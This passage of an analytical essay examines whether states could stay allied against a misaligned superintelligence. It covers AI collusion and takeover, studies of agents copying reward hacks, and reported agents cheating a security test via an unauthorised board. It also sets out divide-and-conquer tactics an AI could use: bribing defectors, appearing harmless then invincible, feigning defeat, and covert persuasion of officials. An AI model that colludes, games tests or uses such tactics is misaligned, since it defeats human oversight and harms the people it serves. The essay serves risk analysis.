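Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a first strike from winning a war. If France made its power grid impossible to hack, it would still face an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Such national defences can give a country more time, but they cannot replace an alliance that includes at least one of the leading powers.

### Whether AIs would side with one another

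Having several AIs protects people only if some of them take the human side. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. AIs trained in entirely different ways might still all turn out misaligned, and AIs in wide use would probably find some way to communicate.

Davidson asks why AIs would make deals only with one another and not with people. A single AI that sided with people could report all the rest. People can also make promises that courts will enforce. AIs plotting a takeover are lying and breaking the law, so they have little reason to trust one another, and revolutionaries often turn on their former allies for the same reason.

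How much people would have to offer an AI depends on what it expects to gain from the plot. Suppose three AIs have a 60 per cent chance of taking over the world together and would share it equally. Each can expect 60 per cent of a third, or 20 per cent, so a reliable promise of anything more should win one of them over. An AI that cares less about each additional gain, as most people do with money, may accept less. If it values a share by its square root, it would settle for just over 12 per cent. But an AI that values every gain equally would refuse even 30 per cent if it thought there was only an even chance that people would keep their word, because it would count the offer as 15 per cent.

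Finnveden doubts that people would make such offers, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. He also thinks that the AIs could arrange for each of them to keep some power after the takeover, instead of relying on promises. People could no longer judge which AIs were telling the truth about the others if the AIs became capable enough. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, argues that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that any tools it gave them for checking its behaviour would contain hidden faults.

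These objections are strongest when every AI involved is far more capable than people. Davidson's case is stronger at an earlier stage, when people can still understand plain evidence of a plot, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of a company's computers. Unity would then make an offer to reward an AI for informing on other AIs more believable. A company can't promise that its government will respect an AI's property, and one government can't promise that a rival won't seize it. In a divided world, an AI could also find a state willing to pay for help against that state's enemies, and this might be worth more to the AI than the reward for informing.

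The chance that at least one of the AIs will expose a plot also depends on how different they are. If four AIs each have an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 76 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always make the same decision, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

### How AI agents behaved together in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a security test. Of these, 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. This is evidence that AI agents can organise themselves without permission, but because their aims were mostly limited to passing the test, it isn't evidence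 that they share a wish to overthrow anyone.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how bad behaviour spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its solution contained a wrong answer. The agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code specially to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

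Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. After the first round, what agents saw their teammates do had a very large effect on whether they cheated.

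| Agents' situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted | 94% | 4% when it showed only honest work |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |
| An honest teammate's warning about a cheat already marked as accepted | 82% | 20% after the same warning about an unmarked cheat |

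Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Early warnings worked much better. In one experiment with unmarked records and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is encouraging for a defence that uses several models, since one of them reported the fault when others copied the cheat. However, Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model that is reliable in one setting may not be in another.

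These agents copied a trick that worked and did not conspire. They did this on one kind of programming task, usually after Vaid had planted the first cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them obeyed the rule. Superintelligences that meant to overthrow humanity would have to agree on a long-term goal, hide it and keep their promises to one another, and none of the experiments tested that. The experiments are more informative about the AIs that people would use for defence. If 1,000 agents guard a network and learn from a common record, a fault in one can spread to most of the others without any conspiracy.

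### When unity weakens a defence

An alliance that used the same AI model everywhere, or put all its forces under one command, would give an attacker a single target. The Incas had this problem when Pizarro captured their emperor. If an attacking AI had a 20 per cent chance of corrupting any one defence system within a year, five countries that relied on the same system would face a 20 per cent chance of having their defences corrupted together.

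| Outcome within a year | One shared system | Five independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least one country loses its defence | 20% | 67% |
| At least three countries do | 20% | 6% |
| All five do | 20% | 0.03% |

Whether separate systems are better than a shared one depends on how many losses the alliance can survive. Power grids and armies should be separate, because four working grids can help to repair a fifth. When a single breach is enough for disaster, as with a laboratory that stores a deadly virus, five separate systems are worse than one unless each is much harder to corrupt. Preventing superintelligence is also a task where one failure is enough, so common minimum standards are more useful than variety.

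The figures for separate systems also assume that the systems are independent. Five countries that bought their AI from five companies might still share a weakness if the companies had used similar data and training methods. Countries could reduce this risk by testing one another's systems, but each would have to reveal something about how its own systems work, which rivals are reluctant to do.

Buterin prefers local defences for a similar reason. He argues that a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for attack, so people should put more effort into making themselves hard to harm (he calls this "armor the sheep") than into hunting for every threat. Kokotajlo agrees that this is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks misalignment may be tolerable in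 weaker AIs, but not in the most powerful ones.

A single country can combine the two approaches. Finnveden thinks local police AIs could not resist a national army of AIs, but suggests that a government could buy military AI from several companies and use different systems in different units. This would make a coup by any one system harder, though it would not help if all the systems colluded.

Members of an alliance therefore gain by sharing warnings, reporting software flaws and agreeing on minimum standards, while also keeping their own commanders and using different AI systems. Even a shared warning network carries some risk, since an AI that broke into it could tell all the members at once to shut down their defences, so each country would need to be able to check a warning before acting on it.

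### The AI Futures Project's proposal

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for preventing the concentration of power that makes Kokotajlo pessimistic about late defences. It describes a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing one another in secret.

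Kokotajlo gives the plan's four principles in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise and excerpt. First, governments would forbid rapid rounds of AI improving AI. Second, companies would publish how they train their models, but not the finished models. Third, these two rules would let other companies and countries catch up. Fourth, governments could undo the progress made under the deal. If it collapsed, they would destroy the data centres built since it began, because otherwise everyone would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

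Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, with no single authority running the system. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials would talk every day without having to trust one another completely. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact to plan a common war while Soviet spies stole American atomic secrets.

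The plan would give Buterin's defences a much better chance, since no AI would be far ahead of the rest and developers would have years to learn which AIs they could trust. But it would also create more places where someone could build a dangerous AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers will publish a method so efficient that a superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. Inspectors could then no longer rely on counting large data centres. The commenter proposes making it a crime to publish such work and placing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant answers that both governments would then know the method, and either could use it secretly. Kokotajlo adds that limits on publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

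Openness is the better choice as long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, because inspectors can find these and a wider group of researchers can check the work. If dangerous AI no longer needed large data centres, spreading the knowledge would be far more dangerous. The plan gives only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

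### What states had agreed by late 2026

Actual cooperation is much more modest. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. These are steps towards the back channel that participants in RAND's exercise wanted.

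Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

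The channel also connects only Washington and Beijing, so on its own it would not have alerted Australia to an incident there in June. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service that month. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They remained divided over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military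 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could make it harder for a misaligned AI to start a war by itself, if the people involved have time to check its advice.

Nearly all of this is about exchanging information. The two governments have announced no joint defence against a misaligned AI and no agreement to cut off its computers, and they are still competing for the chips such an AI would need.

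## Whether humanity could stay united against an AI that tries to divide it

A misaligned AI would have a strong reason to break up an alliance against it. Cortés found local allies in a country that was already divided, but an AI could also try to divide people who had agreed to work together. It might attack them one at a time or offer one of them a better deal, and it could talk to all of them at once.

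### Why members of an alliance hold back

In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) use game theory to explain why people who face a common threat often fail to help its first victims. They study a political conflict between people who want AI only to assist workers and people who want it to replace them, not a war with a superintelligence. In 2022, many digital artists thought image generators were too poor to worry about, but within a year the generators had improved enough to take away many artists' incomes. Artists who wanted to sue had trouble finding lawyers, who did not yet feel threatened. States would be in a similar position if an AI dealt with them one by one.

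In the model, a human side with m separate parts fights an opposing side with n parts and s times the total strength. They fight a series of battles, each between one part of either side, and a part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The human side wins the war once it is n battles ahead and loses once it is m battles behind. With x = sm/n, its chance of winning is

q = (1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ),

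or m/(m + n) if x is exactly 1. Suppose that five equal states face a single AI.

| AI's strength relative to all five states | Chance of winning if united | Chance if divided | Gain from unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 83% | None |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% | 27 points |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 23 points |
| 10 | 9% | 2% | 7 points |
| 100 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 points |

Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity gives the best chance against any sufficiently strong opponent. But the gain from unity becomes very small when the opponent is overwhelming, which affects whether anyone will make sacrifices for it.

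The players in the game are the members of the human side, and each votes either to unite more closely or to leave things as they are. Any member can veto unity. If all agree, each pays a cost c at once. If their side wins, each receives a benefit b every year from then on, but values later years less, at a discount rate r. A member will veto unity if

(b/c) × (q₁ − q₀) / (eʳ − 1) < 1,

where q₁ is the chance of winning if they unite and q₀ the chance if they don't.

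Suppose the AI is twice as strong as the five states together, so unity raises their chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, and each state that joins gives up the equivalent of two years of the benefit of victory. A state that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values victory at 19.5 years of benefit. Unity adds 23 per cent of that, or about 4.6 years' worth, so the state joins. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, victory is worth only 4.5 years of benefit and unity adds about one, so the state refuses. A state joins only if its discount rate is below about 11 per cent. One short-sighted government can therefore prevent all five states from uniting, including the one the AI attacks first.

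Patient governments might not unite either. If two of them expect each other to refuse, neither can change the result by voting yes alone, so everyone refusing is also a stable outcome. A patient government will also refuse unless it believes unity will help. In this example, the state with the 5 per cent discount rate needs a gain of at least 10 points. It will refuse if it thinks the AI is a fifth as strong as the alliance or ten times as strong. Park and Tegmark call the first mistake complacency and the second defeatism.

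An AI that wanted to keep people divided should therefore appear harmless for as long as it can, and then appear invincible. People who are told that unity would make no difference could be discouraged from uniting, even if the claim is false. Yudkowsky and Soares expect resistance to a superintelligence to fail, but they avoid discouraging unity by urging governments to unite before one exists.

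People could also try to divide the other side. If the AI in the example were five rival systems with the same total strength, a united humanity's chance would rise from 33 to 60 per cent. Park and Tegmark see whistleblowers at AI companies as people who weaken the opposing side by leaving it.

The veto makes the model's alliance more fragile than it needs to be, since a real coalition can often go ahead without a reluctant member. But the model's opponent offers the members nothing, and an AI might. Park and Tegmark allow for members who expect to gain if the other side wins, and such a member would refuse to unite even if uniting required no sacrifice. An AI could try to create that expectation.

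### Offers to defectors

An AI could offer a state wealth, victory over a rival or safety from attack. Suppose that defeating the AI is worth 100 to each of the five states, and that a state loses 10 by joining the alliance. If the AI is again twice as strong as all of them together, the alliance has a one-in-three chance of winning, so joining is worth 33 − 10 = 23 to a state. The AI promises a state a reward worth 50 if it stays out. Staying out wrecks the alliance and leaves people a 10 per cent chance of winning. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the AI wins and owes the state its reward. If t is the chance that the AI keeps its word, staying out is worth 10 + 45t. The state does better by accepting the offer if t is above about 29 per cent.

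If the AI were only as strong as the alliance, t would have to be above 50 per cent. A stronger AI can win defectors with less believable promises because the alliance has less to offer them. A guaranteed penalty of 20 for defecting would raise the necessary t from 30 to 74 per cent, so an alliance that can punish defectors is much harder to split. But a government that thinks another member has already accepted an offer will expect the alliance to fail whatever it does itself, and even a small chance of the reward is better than nothing, so a convincing rumour of a secret deal could do nearly as much damage as a real one.

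Bargaining theory helps show when such a promise is credible. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. As in the earlier example of a settlement, each side accepts a deal only if it gets at least what it expects from war. In Goldstein's version, the disputed resources are worth 1 and war destroys a share d of them, so a side with a chance p of winning expects p(1 − d). If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4, so a deal can leave both better off.

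Bargaining can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent and people think it is 50 per cent, the AI demands at least 64 per cent of what there is to share and people demand at least 40 per cent, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because there has never been a war of this kind to learn from and both sides have reason to bluff.

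It can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the two sides agree on equal shares while the odds are even, and a year later the AI's chance of winning has risen to 90 per cent. The AI can now expect 0.72 from a war, so it has no reason to leave people more than 0.28. People who see this coming have reason to fight while the odds are still even, and the AI has reason to strike before they do. Sometimes the bargain itself causes the shift. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether an AI may improve itself and whether people may switch it off, since whichever side gets its way becomes more powerful.

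Goldstein's concern is war between AIs and humanity, but the same reasoning applies to an offer made to one state. A government that lets an AI use its data centres in return for a share of the world afterwards is making a bargain that shifts power to the AI. Once the AI has won, it no longer needs the government, and nobody can make it keep its promise. The promise is more believable if the AI provides benefits in advance, such as weapons or medicines, or if it will still need the same host next year. Providing benefits in advance removes the need for the government's trust, but the AI must already have something to give.

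A government might accept a promise it ought to distrust for several reasons. If it is about to lose a war, it may have little to lose by gambling. Its leaders may care more about staying in office than about what happens to the country in ten years. Goldstein points out that many people may assume AIs will always be docile. A government that thinks it controls an AI will not ask whether the AI will keep a promise, because it will see the arrangement as a purchase rather than a deal with an enemy.

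An alliance also needs a rule that makes desertion easy to recognise. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that states limit their wars by observing conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. A complete ban on dealing with a particular AI would be such a line. If the rule only banned giving the AI too much help, each member could decide for itself how much was too much. But members would give up a lot under a complete ban if the AI were also the best doctor or engineer available.

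Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than people, because someone who steps on an anthill does not bargain with the ants. An AI that strong might make offers only to save itself trouble, and would have almost no reason to keep its promises.

### Persuasion by today's AI systems

An AI could also try to talk people out of an alliance without offering them anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table compares the changes in these ratings with those after a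 chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

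In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up. Governments could therefore limit negotiators to short, delayed messages from an AI and have others check each claim.

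A field experiment gave a very different result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long argument.

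Real-world evidence supports this conclusion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 per cent of voters replied when one American campaign used chatbots to text them in 2026. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

An AI that wanted to split an alliance would therefore probably do better to approach a few officials than whole populations, especially officials who already ask it for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in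 the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones, yet at least three quarters of their users called them helpful. Covert influence may have worked so much better here than in the eight-week experiment because the participants had asked for advice on the subject, so it came up in every conversation. The same would be true for a minister who asked an AI whether to renew a treaty.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for public opinion, which an AI would have to keep influencing, but less reassuring for decisions that are hard to reverse. If a cabinet votes to leave an alliance or to connect a data centre, it may not matter that the ministers later change their minds.

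An AI could also turn allies against one another by spreading suspicion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise their belief in it as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Allies who can quickly check a story with each other would have a similar remedy, as long as the AI has not compromised the channel they use.

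It is less clear how much it would help to know that the AI is an opponent. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people what a chatbot was trying to make them believe and showing them its instructions weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), warning people that an AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much the AI reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. A warning might matter less when the AI has good evidence for its claims, and an AI trying to split an alliance might well have some, since allies sometimes cheat one another.

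None of these studies measures what a superintelligence could do. They tested models from 2025 and 2026, which talked to strangers about low-stakes matters and could not threaten or bribe anyone. A superintelligence might study one official for months and find arguments that no present model could. Its skill would not help with people who refused to talk to it, but it might reach them through friends and colleagues who did.

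### Fear of a common enemy

An attack by an AI might instead bring people together. In 1949, American officers who studied a possible nuclear attack on the Soviet Union expected it to unify most Soviet citizens, and people might react to an AI in the same way. Goldstein notes that humans are very likely to see AIs as outsiders. An AI has no ethnic or religious ties to any state, so it may find it harder to win loyalty than a human invader would.

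Hostility towards all AIs could also do harm. Goldstein warns that leaders might blame AIs for unemployment and start a war as a distraction. People might then attack the AIs that could have helped defend them, or reject a settlement that would have left them better off.

Fear unites people only against an enemy they can identify. In RAND's exercise, some officials suspected China and wanted to mobilise against it. A misaligned AI might also be popular, with millions of customers who would lose money or medical care if governments shut it down. In Park and Tegmark's terms, the cost of unity would be high and obvious while the benefit was still uncertain. A failed attack that did serious damage and was clearly the work of an AI would unite people most effectively, but a capable AI has good reason to avoid one.

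Even a successful alliance may break up once its members no longer fear their enemy. In 1912 Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia joined forces against the Ottoman Empire and defeated its divided armies one after another. Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece about a month after the peace treaty, in a quarrel over the conquered land. An AI could exploit this tendency by pretending to be defeated and waiting for the winners to fight each other.

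### How long the alliance would have to last

To use all the time that unity gains, an alliance has to last as long as the delay. By the earlier estimate for five equal groups, that is about ten weeks if the AI's strength doubles every month and 28 months if it doubles every year. A ban on superintelligence until 2040, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, would have to last about 14 years. Suppose each of five members has an independent 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year.

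| Time needed | Chance that all five remain | Chance that at least four remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 90% | Over 99% |
| 28 months | 29% | 70% |
| 14 years | 0.06% | 1% |

If each member's chance of leaving is only 2 per cent a year, there is a 24 per cent chance that all five remain for 14 years and a 64 per cent chance that at least four do. In reality, one departure would make others more likely, while a visible attack might stop members from leaving for a time. The 10 per cent figure is a guess, and an AI that tried to influence the members' governments could raise it.

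A short alliance against an AI that has already revealed itself therefore looks feasible, even if the members distrust one another. The main difficulty would be forming it in time. An alliance that must last for years is unlikely to survive if any member can wreck it, particularly while the AI is hidden and members have to make sacrifices for unity every day. It has a better chance if it can survive losing a member, if deserters face a penalty they can't avoid, and if it depends on a few things inspectors can check, such as large data centres and the supply of chips. People could then go on disagreeing about almost everything else, and an AI would have to win over one of the few governments that control those resources rather than any government willing to listen.
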